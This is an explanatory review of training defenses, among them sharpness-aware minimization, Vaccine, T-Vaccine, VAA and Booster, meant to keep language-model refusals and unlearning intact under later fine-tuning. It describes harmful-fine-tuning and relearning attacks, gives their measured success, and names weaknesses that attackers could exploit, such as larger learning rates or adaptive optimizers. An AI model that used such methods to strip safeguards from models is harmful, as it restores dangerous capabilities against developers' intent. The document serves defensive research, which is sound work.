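# Perturbation-aware and flatness-based training for durable safety fine-tuning and unlearning

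## How fine-tuning undoes safety training, and what flatness means

Perturbation-aware training and flatness-based training aim to make a language model's safeguards harder to remove. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to lose dangerous knowledge, but a short period of further training can reverse either one. Further training works by changing the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. To prepare for such changes, the developer can shift the weights, or the signals inside the network, slightly in a damaging direction during safety training and train the model to behave well anyway. Alternatively, the developer can steer the weights into a region where small changes make little difference. Developers hope that either approach will reduce the damage from later fine-tuning.

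### Safety alignment and how it comes off

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, some of it harmful, so it learns to continue harmful text too. Safety alignment is later training that makes the model refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave safely. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs harmful prompts with safe answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers. The other common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that human raters prefer. Both methods produce refusals by changing the model's weights, and any later training will change those same weights again.

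In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how little fine-tuning it takes to undo safety training. They fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune, on 10 to 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers. Both models lost most of their safety training, even for kinds of request that the examples didn't cover. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough, at a cost below 20 cents. Ten other examples, which contained nothing toxic and only taught the model to put obedience first, also compromised both models' safety. These models are long out of date, but the experiment defined the problem that later defenses address.

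Fine-tuning on data that includes harmful examples is called harmful fine-tuning. Benign fine-tuning uses only ordinary task data, and the evidence on whether it weakens safety is mixed. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on popular instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly also weakened safety, though less than harmful examples did. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) found in *Vaccine* that fine-tuning without harmful examples did not break alignment on any of the three tasks they tried. The data may explain the difference. Alpaca and Dolly are general collections in which the answer nearly always complies with the request, whereas the main task in the *Vaccine* analysis, SST2, is labelling the sentiment of film reviews.

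Fine-tuning does more damage to safety as the share of harmful examples in the data grows. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, aligned Llama2-7B by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, then trained it on 1,000 examples from the SST2 sentiment task, replacing a share of them with harmful ones. With no harmful examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 1.3% of harmful test prompts. This rose to 21.9% at a 5% share (50 examples), 33.7% at 10%, and 61.7% at 20%. Accuracy on the sentiment task stayed between 91.7% and 93.1% across those three shares, so monitoring task accuracy alone would not have revealed the damage. The effect also varies considerably between models. The same attack at a 10% share produced 64.3% unsafe answers from Gemma2-9B and 25.5% from Qwen2-7B.

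Two losses help track how such a run changes the model. A loss measures how poorly the model predicts a given set of answers, and training works by reducing it. The alignment loss is the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts, and it is low when the model refuses reliably. In *Vaccine*, Huang and colleagues found that this loss ends up higher when a larger share of the fine-tuning data is harmful. The harmful loss is the loss on harmful answers. In *Booster*, Huang and colleagues found that training on harmful data quickly lowers it, even on harmful examples outside the training set, while training on SST2 alone raises it slightly.

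### Unlearning and relearning

A model that refuses to explain something still has the knowledge. Unlearning is training meant to take the knowledge out. Developers divide the data into a forget set, whose influence should go, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, distinguish two ways of doing it. Exact unlearning means training a new model from scratch on the retain set, which costs too much for large models. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model so that it behaves roughly as the retrained one would. The usual form is

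$$\min_{w}\; \ell_f(w) + \lambda\, \ell_r(w)$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $\ell_f$ is the forget loss, $\ell_r$ is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The sign of the forget loss is easy to get wrong. It is low when the model performs *badly* on the forget set, because minimizing it is how the unlearning happens.

Unlearning is attractive for dangerous knowledge because it adds a second line of defense. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model that has unlearned such knowledge can provide little of it even when a user gets past its refusals.

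A relearning attack fine-tunes the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set to bring the knowledge back. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, ran one on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model they had trained to unlearn hazardous biology. After unlearning, the model answered 26% of four-option biology questions correctly, about the same as guessing. Accuracy rose to 43% after a single pass over 20 forget-set samples. It reached 61% with 40 samples and 63% with 60, close to the original model's accuracy. Sixty samples can hardly contain the answers to a whole benchmark, so unlearning had probably blocked access to most of the knowledge rather than removed it.

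### Who controls the training

Whether a defense is any use depends on what the attacker can touch, and the literature works with two quite different settings.

In the first, a provider sells fine-tuning as a service. The provider aligns its model (the alignment stage), then trains it on a dataset that a customer uploads (the customer fine-tuning stage) and serves the result from its own machines. The customer never holds the weights. An attacker in the customer's position can choose the data and very little else. When Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only training setting OpenAI let them change was the number of passes over the data. Defense is difficult because the provider aligns the model before it sees any customer's data. Huang's group makes this assumption in both papers, and *Booster* also assumes that nobody can cleanly separate harmful examples from benign ones after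 the upload. The provider can also intervene during customer fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards, but it has to repeat that work for every fine-tuning request, whereas it only has to change the alignment stage once.

In the second setting, the weights are public. The attacker chooses the data, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the learning rate (the size of each change), the number of steps and which weights to update, and can try many combinations and keep the best. The developer can act only before release. Tamper resistance, the amount of fine-tuning or other weight modification that a safeguard survives, is much harder to achieve here because the safeguard must withstand the best attack anyone finds. A good result in the provider setting therefore doesn't automatically carry over. For example, *Booster* tests attacks at a learning rate fixed in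 advance, but an attacker with the weights can choose a different one.

Many of the experiments in both settings use low-rank adapters, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only an addition to it,

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. The number of columns in $B$ (equally, of rows in $A$) is the rank $r$. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 32 for it holds about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the original model, and afterwards the user can add $BA$ into $W_0$ and run the model as usual. For tamper resistance, the thing to notice is that LoRA limits the directions in which the weights can move, and puts no limit on how far. *Booster* uses rank-32 adapters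 for its alignment stage and its attacks alike. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, has many more directions available.

### Measures and datasets

Most experiments on refusal use BeaverTails, a dataset from Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023). It holds 333,963 question-answer pairs, 99,734 of them distinct, covering 14 categories of harm such as violence, drug abuse and privacy violation. Paid annotators marked each pair safe or unsafe, and Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on the labels. The harmful score is the share of a model's answers to harmful prompts that such a classifier judges unsafe. *Booster* computes it over 1,000 BeaverTails test prompts. The percentages of unsafe answers given above are harmful scores.

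Small differences in harmful score are not very reliable, because annotators agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label only about 82% of the time. In *Booster*, the defender's data, the attacker's harmful data, the test prompts and the classifier all derive from BeaverTails, so a defense could do well in these tests and still fail against other kinds of harmful data.

The standard test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of several thousand four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from Li and colleagues. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, they wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. In their interpretation, a model that scores badly probably lacks what a weapon-maker would need, but one that scores well may still be unable to put the pieces together. Fan and colleagues define unlearning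 effectiveness as one minus accuracy on WMDP, so pure guessing gives 0.75. Their model scored 0.74 after unlearning, then 0.57, 0.39 and 0.37 under the three attacks.

MUSE, the benchmark from Lee and colleagues, tests the removal of copyrighted or private text. Its forget sets are the Harry Potter books and a collection of BBC news articles. For the verbatim score, the model is given the opening of a passage, and its continuation is compared with the real one for overlap. The knowledge score measures the same kind of overlap for answers to questions about the text. Successful unlearning produces low scores on the forget set and a high knowledge score on the retain set, which for the books consists of pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki. MUSE also tests whether an outsider can tell that the model was once trained on the forget set (privacy leakage) and how well unlearning handles large or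 repeated removal requests.

### Slope, curvature and three notions of sharpness

Write $L(w)$ for the loss at weights $w$. It helps to picture a landscape in which every setting of the weights is a location and the loss is the height of the ground, though the real landscape has billions of dimensions. The gradient $g = \nabla L(w)$ is the vector that points in the direction of steepest ascent, and its length $\|g\|$ is the slope in that direction. Training takes repeated steps against the gradient. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It gives the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, in any direction $u$ of length one, as $u^\top H u$. A Taylor expansion puts the pieces together for a small displacement $e$:

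$$L(w+e) \approx L(w) + g^\top e + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top H e$$

At the bottom of a valley the gradient is zero, so only the last term is left. Moving the weights a distance of 0.1 then raises the loss by 0.005 if the curvature in that direction is 1, and by 5 if it is 1,000.

*Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) defines sharpness, in plain terms, as how quickly the loss changes in some neighbourhood of the weights. Flatness is the opposite. Researchers make this precise in at least three ways, which can give conflicting results.

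The worst-case version takes the most damaging displacement within a radius $\rho$, as Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, do:

$$\max_{\|e\|\le\rho} L(w+e) - L(w)$$

The average version adds Gaussian noise $\delta$ of variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight and measures the expected loss, $\mathbb{E}[L(w+\delta)]$, or how far it exceeds $L(w)$. The third version is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, $\lambda_{\max}$, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

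Near a minimum, a Taylor expansion gives a worst-case rise in loss of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$, so the first and third notions agree there. The average rise is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$ times the sum of all the eigenvalues, which can be very different. Suppose a model has a million weights, with curvature 1,000 in one direction and 0.001 in all the others. For noise with a typical length of $\rho$, the average rise is about 500,000 times smaller than the worst-case rise, because random noise usually has only a tiny component along the high-curvature direction.

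Fine-tuning follows a gradient rather than moving the weights at random, and a gradient on harmful answers is likely to point towards weights where refusals fail, since making compliance more probable makes refusal less probable. A model can therefore be very flat under random noise and still be fragile under attack. Measuring flatness under the worst-case perturbation is more cautious, but it may overstate the danger, because a real attacker follows the gradient of a different loss and will not usually find the exact worst direction.

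Away from a minimum, slope matters more than curvature. An aligned model is near a minimum of its alignment loss, but its harmful loss is high and generally has a nonzero gradient. A loss with a constant slope has no curvature but is still easy to reduce. Flatness of the harmful loss therefore has to mean a small gradient as well as low curvature, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian measures only curvature.

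### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret and colleagues turned the worst-case notion into a training method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Their purpose had nothing to do with safety. They wanted models that perform better on data outside the training set, and on a standard image-classification test SAM cut one network's error from 2.2% to 1.6%. The objective is

$$\min_w \max_{\|e\|\le\rho} L(w+e)$$

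so training minimizes the highest loss within a distance $\rho$, the perturbation radius, and no longer just the loss at $w$.

The inner maximization has no exact solution in practice, because the loss of a deep network is highly non-convex, as *X-SAM* (2026) notes in a recent restatement of the problem. SAM settles for an approximation. For a small radius, drop the curvature term from the Taylor expansion:

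$$\max_{\|e\|\le\rho} L(w+e) \approx L(w) + \max_{\|e\|\le\rho} g^\top e$$

The product $g^\top e$ is largest when $e$ points the same way as $g$ and is as long as the radius allows. That gives the normalized-gradient solution

$$\hat e = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

and substituting it back, with $g^\top g = \|g\|^2$, gives

$$L(w+\hat e) \approx L(w) + \rho\,\|g\|$$

To first order, then, SAM minimizes the loss plus a penalty on the slope.

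Each training step computes the gradient at $w$, moves uphill by $\hat e$, computes a second gradient there, then returns to $w$ and takes an ordinary downhill step with that second gradient. Computing two gradients roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Because $\hat e$ depends on $w$, a full derivative would include a term for that dependence. Foret and colleagues leave it out for speed, and in a first experiment they were surprised to find that including it made results worse.

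Curvature still enters through the second gradient, which is approximately $g + \rho H g/\|g\|$. This expression is the gradient of $L + \rho\|g\|$, which follows from the derivative of the slope $\|g\|$ that Fan and colleagues work out. SAM thus penalizes curvature along the current gradient direction without computing the Hessian. It doesn't search for the most curved direction, and at an exact minimum, where $g$ is zero, the first-order penalty vanishes however sharp the valley is. Small random batches rarely produce a gradient of exactly zero, so the method keeps working in training, but its single step can still miss the worst case that the objective specifies.

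### Four losses that a method might flatten

SAM was originally used to flatten a single loss, but a defender of safety training can work on at least four. *Vaccine* works on the alignment loss by perturbing hidden activations. *Booster* works on the harmful loss by reducing how much one harmful gradient step lowers it. Fan and colleagues apply SAM to the forget loss. The fourth is the loss on the customer's own task.

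| Loss | Value the defender wants | What an attack does to it | What flatness would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment loss | Low | Raises it | Refusals survive a displacement of the weights |
| Harmful loss | High | Lowers it | At a high value, the attacker has little slope to descend |
| Forget loss | Low | Raises it | The removed knowledge stays out of reach after a displacement |
| Customer task loss | Low after customer fine-tuning | Nothing directly; it falls as the customer's training proceeds | Many nearby settings of the weights do the task equally well, so the provider can pick one that still refuses |

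Flatness alone can be misleading for the harmful loss, because the defender needs that loss to be flat at a high value. If it is flat at a low value, the model already gives harmful answers and will keep giving them when the weights change. The defender also needs the ordinary prediction loss on a forget set to be flat at a high value.

A high plateau protects only as far as it extends, and only against an attacker whose optimizer does not compensate for the smaller slope. A learning rate ten times larger makes up for a slope ten times smaller, and Adam, the most common family of optimizers for language models, does much of this automatically because it rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient. For the alignment and forget losses, the weakness is that flatness within a radius $\rho$ gives no assurance beyond it, and the standard attack in *Booster* takes 2,000 steps (1,000 examples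 in batches of 10, over 20 passes).

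## Vaccine: training refusals to survive shifts in hidden activations

Vaccine was one of the first defenses designed to counter harmful fine-tuning. The provider applies it during the alignment stage and needs only the usual safe demonstrations. The method resembles SAM but perturbs the model's activations instead of its weights. Activations are the vectors that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer. Huang and colleagues chose them because of a pattern they found when comparing models before and after an attack.

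### Harmful embedding drift

Vaccine compares the output of each attention layer (the part of the network that mixes information between tokens) in Llama2-7B after alignment and again after customer fine-tuning, using the same safe demonstrations both times. Embedding drift is the L2 distance between the two sets of outputs. It grew with the share of harmful examples in the customer's data, so the paper calls the effect harmful embedding drift.

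Some drift is unavoidable. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and fine-tuning changes that matrix by $\Delta W$, the output becomes

$$(W+\Delta W)\,x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

A weight change of $\Delta W$ moves the activation for input $x$ by $\Delta W x$. Drift is this movement on the safe demonstrations, and benign fine-tuning also causes some of it.

Huang and colleagues conjecture that drift breaks alignment because the shifted activations no longer encode the right information about the prompt. Elsewhere they call drift the cause outright, but their evidence doesn't establish that. Drift and harmful score both rise with the share of harmful fine-tuning data. In a single run, drift began to climb at around step 1,000 and the alignment loss at around step 1,500. That order fits their account, but it would also appear if the weight changes caused both. A model with no safety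 training drifted less than the aligned one and was far more harmful, so you can't judge how unsafe a model is from the amount of drift alone. A more direct test would be to add the measured drift to an aligned model's activations and check whether refusals fail more often than under a random shift of the same length.

### The algorithm

Vaccine trains the model to keep its alignment loss low under the worst shift of bounded size. Write $e_l$ for the activations at layer $l$ and $\epsilon_l$ for the shift added there. With $L$ layers and $N$ safe demonstrations, each a harmful prompt $x_i$ with a safe answer $y_i$, the problem is

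$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|(\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_L)\|\le\rho}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(x_i,y_i;\,w,\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_L)$$

As in SAM, a first-order approximation gives a normalized-gradient solution, except that the gradient is now taken with respect to the activations:

$$\epsilon_l=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}}{\|(\nabla_{e_1}\mathcal{L},\dots,\nabla_{e_L}\mathcal{L})\|}$$

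The denominator is the length of all the layers' gradients joined into one vector, so the shifts, joined the same way, have length $\rho$. If a network had two layers with gradients of length 3 and 4, the joint length would be 5. With $\rho=2$, the shifts would have lengths 1.2 and 1.6, which give a joint length of 2. The shift is larger in layers where the alignment loss is more sensitive.

Like SAM, Vaccine makes two forward-backward passes over each batch. The first computes the activation gradients, which determine the shifts. The second adds the shifts at every layer and computes the gradient that updates the weights. On Llama2-7B, each step took 0.73 seconds, compared with 0.37 for ordinary alignment, and used almost no extra memory.

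Huang and colleagues use LoRA for both training stages. They train one adapter on the safe demonstrations, merge it into the base model, and then train a new adapter on the customer's data. Reusing a single adapter for both stages weakened Vaccine on the SST2 sentiment task, raising the harmful score from 48.9 to 55.2, but made little difference on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

### Why shifting activations differs from shifting weights

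When weights are perturbed, the same change to the weights is used for every token of every prompt. If SAM adds a matrix $E$ to a layer's weights, the layer's output for an input $x$ shifts by $Ex$, so similar inputs shift in similar ways. Vaccine instead computes a separate shift for each token of each example, so it can train against combinations of shifts that no single weight change could produce. A real attacker changes weights and so can't produce those combinations.

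Weight perturbations use the gradient with respect to the weights, which for a linear layer is $\sum_t g_t x_t^\top$, where $x_t$ is the input at token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to the output there. Contributions from different tokens can cancel in this sum, whereas Vaccine avoids cancellation by using each $g_t$ separately. It's hard to say whether perturbing weights or activations is the stricter test, because a radius in activation units can't be compared directly with one in weight units.

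### What the original experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, OPT-2.7B and Vicuna-7B, all long superseded. They aligned each model on 2,000 safe BeaverTails demonstrations, then fine-tuned it on task data with a share of harmful BeaverTails examples mixed in. The harmful score comes from 500 test prompts. These are the results for Llama2-7B with 1,000 customer examples from SST2:

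| Harmful share | Harmful score, ordinary alignment | Harmful score, Vaccine | Task accuracy, ordinary alignment | Task accuracy, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6 | 42.4 | 94.2 | 92.6 |
| 1% | 49.8 | 42.2 | 94.4 | 92.6 |
| 5% | 52.6 | 42.8 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 48.2 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 56.6 | 94.2 | 95.0 |

In the headline result, with 5% harmful data, Vaccine lowered the harmful score by 9.8 points and accuracy by 1.8 points compared with ordinary alignment. But its harmful score was already 6.2 points lower with no harmful data, so much of the gain comes from the model being safer after ordinary task training rather than from resistance to harmful examples. Vaccine did hold up better between 0% and 5% harmful data, where its score rose by 0.4 points, against 4.0 for ordinary alignment. Between 0% and 20%, however, its score rose by more, 14.2 points against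 11.4. The 3.4-point gap left at 20% could easily be chance, given that the test used 500 prompts.

The models were also poorly aligned. The Vaccine model gave unsafe answers to 43.8% of harmful prompts before any customer fine-tuning, which leaves limited room to measure damage from an attack. The attack was also mild, because Huang and colleagues fine-tuned at a low learning rate. They write that they did so because a higher rate made the harmful effect stronger without improving task accuracy.

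When 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Vaccine cut the harmful score by 13.8 points on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, but by only 3.4 points on GSM8K.

A larger perturbation radius improves safety but reduces accuracy. As $\rho$ rose from 0.01 to 2 to 10, the harmful score fell from 54.4 to 49.0 to 44.2, and task accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.6% to 89.0%. The alignment loss in the same experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. Raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 1 cut the alignment loss at the end of the attack from 0.0437 to 0.0075, but the harmful score stayed at 54.4. Keeping the loss low on the training demonstrations evidently isn't enough to keep the model safe on new prompts.

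The direction of a perturbation matters as well as its size. Random Gaussian perturbations with a variance of 0.01 gave a harmful score of 53.6 and lowered task accuracy to 69.6%. Stronger noise lowered the harmful score to 16.6, but the model then labelled only 46.6% of film reviews correctly, worse than guessing, so the low score probably reflects a broken model.

Huang and colleagues tried to save time by computing the perturbation only occasionally, and one result is difficult to explain. Computing it once every 100 steps worked almost as well as every step (51.0 against 50.4, with ordinary alignment at 59.2), but once every 10,000 steps still gave 53.2. Alignment takes about 20,000 steps in their set-up, so under the algorithm as written, only two updates used a perturbation. Two updates can hardly teach a model robustness, so either separate runs differ by several points by chance,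 or the code does something that the written algorithm doesn't.

### T-Vaccine: perturbing some layers

In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), including Huang, tested whether every layer needs a perturbation by perturbing only the first layers of Llama2-7B and varying how many. Perturbing about 20 layers gave a harmful score of 14.6, compared with 23.8 for all 32. The last ten or so layers also had small gradients on harmful examples, which suggested that gradient size could be used to choose layers without trying every combination.

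T-Vaccine periodically runs a batch of harmful examples through the model and records the gradient norm $s_l$ at each layer. It then samples a handful of layers at each step, eight by default, with probability

$$p_l=\frac{s_l}{\sum_k s_k}$$

It perturbs and trains only those layers and freezes the rest for that step. The chosen layers share the perturbation budget $\rho$. Frozen layers need no stored gradients, so peak memory on Llama2-7B fell from 34.3 GB to 23.5 GB, low enough to fit on a consumer graphics card.

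Liu and colleagues used an enriched version of the BeaverTails alignment data, which produced much safer starting models. With no harmful customer data, ordinary alignment scored 1.0. This makes their experiment a better test of Vaccine than the original one. At a 10% harmful share, ordinary alignment scored 30.9, Vaccine 23.8 and T-Vaccine 15.0. At 20%, the scores were 71.9, 45.7 and 30.3. So Vaccine can help substantially against larger harmful shares when the initial alignment is sound, though 45.7 would still be too high for most providers. On Qwen2-7B there was almost nothing to defend against, since ordinary alignment scored 2.6, Vaccine 2.7 and T-Vaccine 2.4.

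The comparison doesn't isolate the reason for T-Vaccine's advantage. T-Vaccine changes both which layers it perturbs and which it trains at each step, and it uses 200 harmful examples that Vaccine doesn't use.

### Vulnerability-Aware Alignment: protecting the fragile examples

*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning erases some safe demonstrations more readily than others. Largely the same prompts flip from safe to harmful answers, whatever the customer's task or the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. The loss on these examples is also more sensitive to changes in the weights.

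Their method, VAA, first stages a practice attack on an aligned model, using the Alpaca instruction data with 10% harmful examples. Any demonstration that flips at least once goes into a vulnerable group. VAA then repeats the alignment with a sampler that favours whichever group currently has the higher objective. For group $i$ with loss $\ell_i$, that objective is

$$f_i(w)=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(w)+\lambda\,\ell_i(w+\epsilon_i)$$

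where $\epsilon_i$ is a SAM-style step up the group's own loss and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. VAA therefore perturbs weights, not activations. It also costs about 1.5 times as much as ordinary alignment, compared with twice as much for Vaccine, because it perturbs few steps early on.

Chen and colleagues attacked a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by fully fine-tuning it on data that was 10% harmful. Averaged over four tasks, ordinary alignment scored 34.5, Vaccine 31.3 and VAA 24.8, where lower is better. Vaccine did worse than ordinary alignment on AlpacaEval (32.5 against 30.5). On the newer Qwen2.5-7B, after five passes over SST2, ordinary alignment scored 33.1, Vaccine 29.5 and VAA 22.1. The grouping seems to account for most of VAA's advantage over Vaccine. On SST2 with the Llama model, VAA scored 20.0 with grouping and 26.4 without it, close to Vaccine's 27.7. Moving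 the perturbation from activations to weights made little difference by comparison.

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) retested Vaccine under harsher conditions in *Learning to Stay Safe*. They trained five newer models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples for 20 passes, with no benign data mixed in. Plain fine-tuning produced an attack success rate of about 97%, and Vaccine reduced it only to 86–89%.

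### Whether the simulated shift resembles an attack

Vaccine computes its perturbation entirely from safe demonstrations. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combine Vaccine with Booster and write that perturbing in this way protects exactly the neighbourhood that a later harmful step would explore. They don't measure this, and their experiment is too small to test it. They used ten test prompts, and rerunning one configuration moved its refusal rate from 20% to 40%.

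A single linear layer shows where the claim could fail. Let the attacker take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on a harmful example with input $x_h$, and let $g_h$ be the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to the layer's output. The activation for a safe demonstration with input $x$ then shifts by

$$-\eta\,(x_h^\top x)\,g_h$$

Vaccine's shift points along $g_a$, the gradient of the alignment loss, so it matches the attacker's shift only to the extent that $g_a$ and $g_h$ point in opposite directions. Some agreement is likely, since both shifts make the safe answer less probable. But the attacker's shift raises the probability of a particular harmful answer, while Vaccine's raises the probability of whatever alternatives were already most likely under the model, which could be a different refusal or nonsense.

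Huang and colleagues report the size of the drift and plot it in two dimensions. The plot shows the activations of many prompts moving in the same direction when a high share of the fine-tuning data is harmful. They don't report the angle between that common movement and Vaccine's perturbation, which would be the natural way to check whether the two align. Vaccine's advantage over random noise is indirect evidence that its perturbation direction is useful, but it only shows that the gradient of the alignment loss is a better guess than a random direction.

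Vaccine also does not control how easily an attacker can reduce the harmful loss. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le et al., 2026) derives bounds for a simplified, strongly convex loss in which the speed of harmful fine-tuning depends on the curvature of the harmful loss and the size of its gradients during fine-tuning. Vaccine's objective contains neither quantity. The reliance on BeaverTails could also hide the problem, because nobody has systematically tested these defenses on harmful data from other distributions, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026).

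T-Vaccine uses harmful examples to choose layers and VAA uses them to sort the demonstrations, but neither uses them to choose the direction of the perturbation.

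## Booster: reducing what one harmful gradient step can achieve

Booster simulates an attack whose direction is computed from harmful answers. Besides the usual safe demonstrations, the provider needs a second dataset that pairs harmful prompts with harmful answers. During alignment, the provider uses this dataset to estimate how much an attacker would gain from one training step, and trains the model to keep that gain small. Huang and colleagues presented the method as a talk at ICLR 2025.

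### Harmful perturbation

Each fine-tuning step moves the weights against a gradient computed on some of the customer's data. When that data is harmful, Huang and colleagues call the movement a harmful perturbation and consider it the root cause of broken alignment. As evidence, they show that fine-tuning an aligned Llama2-7B on harmful data alone steadily raised its harmful score, while fine-tuning it on SST2 alone hardly changed the score.

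"Root cause" is a strong term for this. The comparison shows that the harmful examples do the damage when a customer mixes them with SST2, but it doesn't show what they change inside the model. It also doesn't cover general instruction data such as Alpaca, which can weaken safety on its own. Booster addresses only the rapid fall in harmful loss that harmful fine-tuning causes.

### The objective

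Write $f(w)$ for the alignment loss, $h(w)$ for the harmful loss and $g=\nabla h(w)$ for the gradient of the harmful loss. Booster minimizes

$$f(w)+\lambda\left[h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the drop in harmful loss after one simulated attack step of length $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that drop relative to the alignment loss. By default, $\lambda$ is 5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

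The bracket contains a difference because rewarding a high harmful loss directly can make training unstable. TAR, a defense released about a month earlier, tries to keep the harmful loss itself high after a simulated attack. When Huang and colleagues tried a term of that kind, the harmful loss exploded and the model ended up repeating a single word whatever the prompt. Booster's bracket avoids the incentive to raise the harmful loss everywhere, because adding a constant to that loss leaves the difference unchanged.

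### Three gradients per step

Write $u=g/\|g\|$ for the direction of the harmful gradient. At each training step, Booster computes $\nabla f(w)$ on a batch of safe demonstrations and $\nabla h(w)$ on a batch of harmful answers. It then moves the weights to $w-\alpha u$ and computes the harmful gradient again on the same harmful batch. Finally it returns to $w$ and makes the real update, with learning rate $\eta$:

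$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\Big(\nabla f(w)+\lambda\big[\nabla h(w)-\nabla h(w-\alpha u)\big]\Big)$$

This only approximates the gradient of the objective because Booster, like SAM, ignores how the step direction changes with $w$. Huang and colleagues borrow this shortcut from meta-learning, which trains a model so that it adapts well to later training.

A short calculation shows what the shortcut costs. With $H$ for the Hessian of the harmful loss, the part of the gradient that Booster keeps is approximately $\alpha Hu$, and the part it drops is approximately

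$$-\frac{\alpha^2}{\|g\|}\,H\,(I-uu^\top)\,Hu$$

The dropped part contains an extra factor of $\alpha$, so it is negligible for a small enough step. But it also has $\|g\|$ in the denominator, so it matters more as Booster reduces the slope.

*Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (Karakida, Takase and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of computation as a way to penalize the slope of an ordinary training loss. The forward version computes the second gradient uphill from the current weights, and the backward version computes it downhill. SAM is closely related to the forward version, while Booster's update has the backward form. The forward version gave better test accuracy in the paper's image-classification experiments, but that has little bearing on safety. The paper also shows that the difference between the two gradients reflects the average curvature along the line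 between the two points. In Booster, an attacker would start along that line, so the backward version is a natural choice for a defense.

### Flatness only to first order

Huang and colleagues don't expand the bracket, but a Taylor expansion shows what it rewards:

$$h(w)-h(w-\alpha u)\approx \alpha\|g\|-\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,u^\top Hu$$

The first term penalizes the slope of the harmful loss, so to first order Booster optimizes for flatness. The second term has a minus sign, so higher curvature along the attack direction lowers the objective.

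Suppose the slope is 2, the curvature along $u$ is 4 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The bracket is then $0.2-0.02=0.18$. Training could reduce it to 0.10 either by lowering the slope to 1.2 or by raising the curvature to 20. On a perfectly quadratic loss, the extra curvature would help the defender. The minimum along $u$ would be 0.1 away instead of 0.5, and an attacker moving along that line could lower the harmful loss by at most 0.1 instead of 0.5. But real losses aren't quadratic, and a real attacker changes direction after every step.

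A fixed step length can also make the model look better protected than it is. If the weights sit near the bottom of a narrow valley in the harmful loss, a step of length $\alpha$ overshoots and lands on the opposite slope. With a slope of 0.2 and a curvature of 20, the bracket is $-0.08$, which looks like excellent protection, but an attacker taking smaller steps wouldn't overshoot. The paper reports no curvature measurements, so it's unclear whether training ever produces such weights.

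SAM treats curvature the opposite way from Booster. SAM's uphill step raises the loss by an amount that *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) calls ascent-direction sharpness, and the curvature term in the expansion of this amount has a plus sign. The difference is easy to miss because "flat" can describe both goals. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents its defense as a search for flat regions of the harmful loss, although its flatness update reduces to Booster's when the weight on the bracket is constant.

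### The harmful loss stays low

Booster doesn't produce the high, flat harmful loss a defender would ideally want. Over 10,000 steps, the harmful loss rose from 1.58 to 3.92 under ordinary alignment but only to 1.74 under Booster, even though the alignment loss fell to about 0.02 in both cases.

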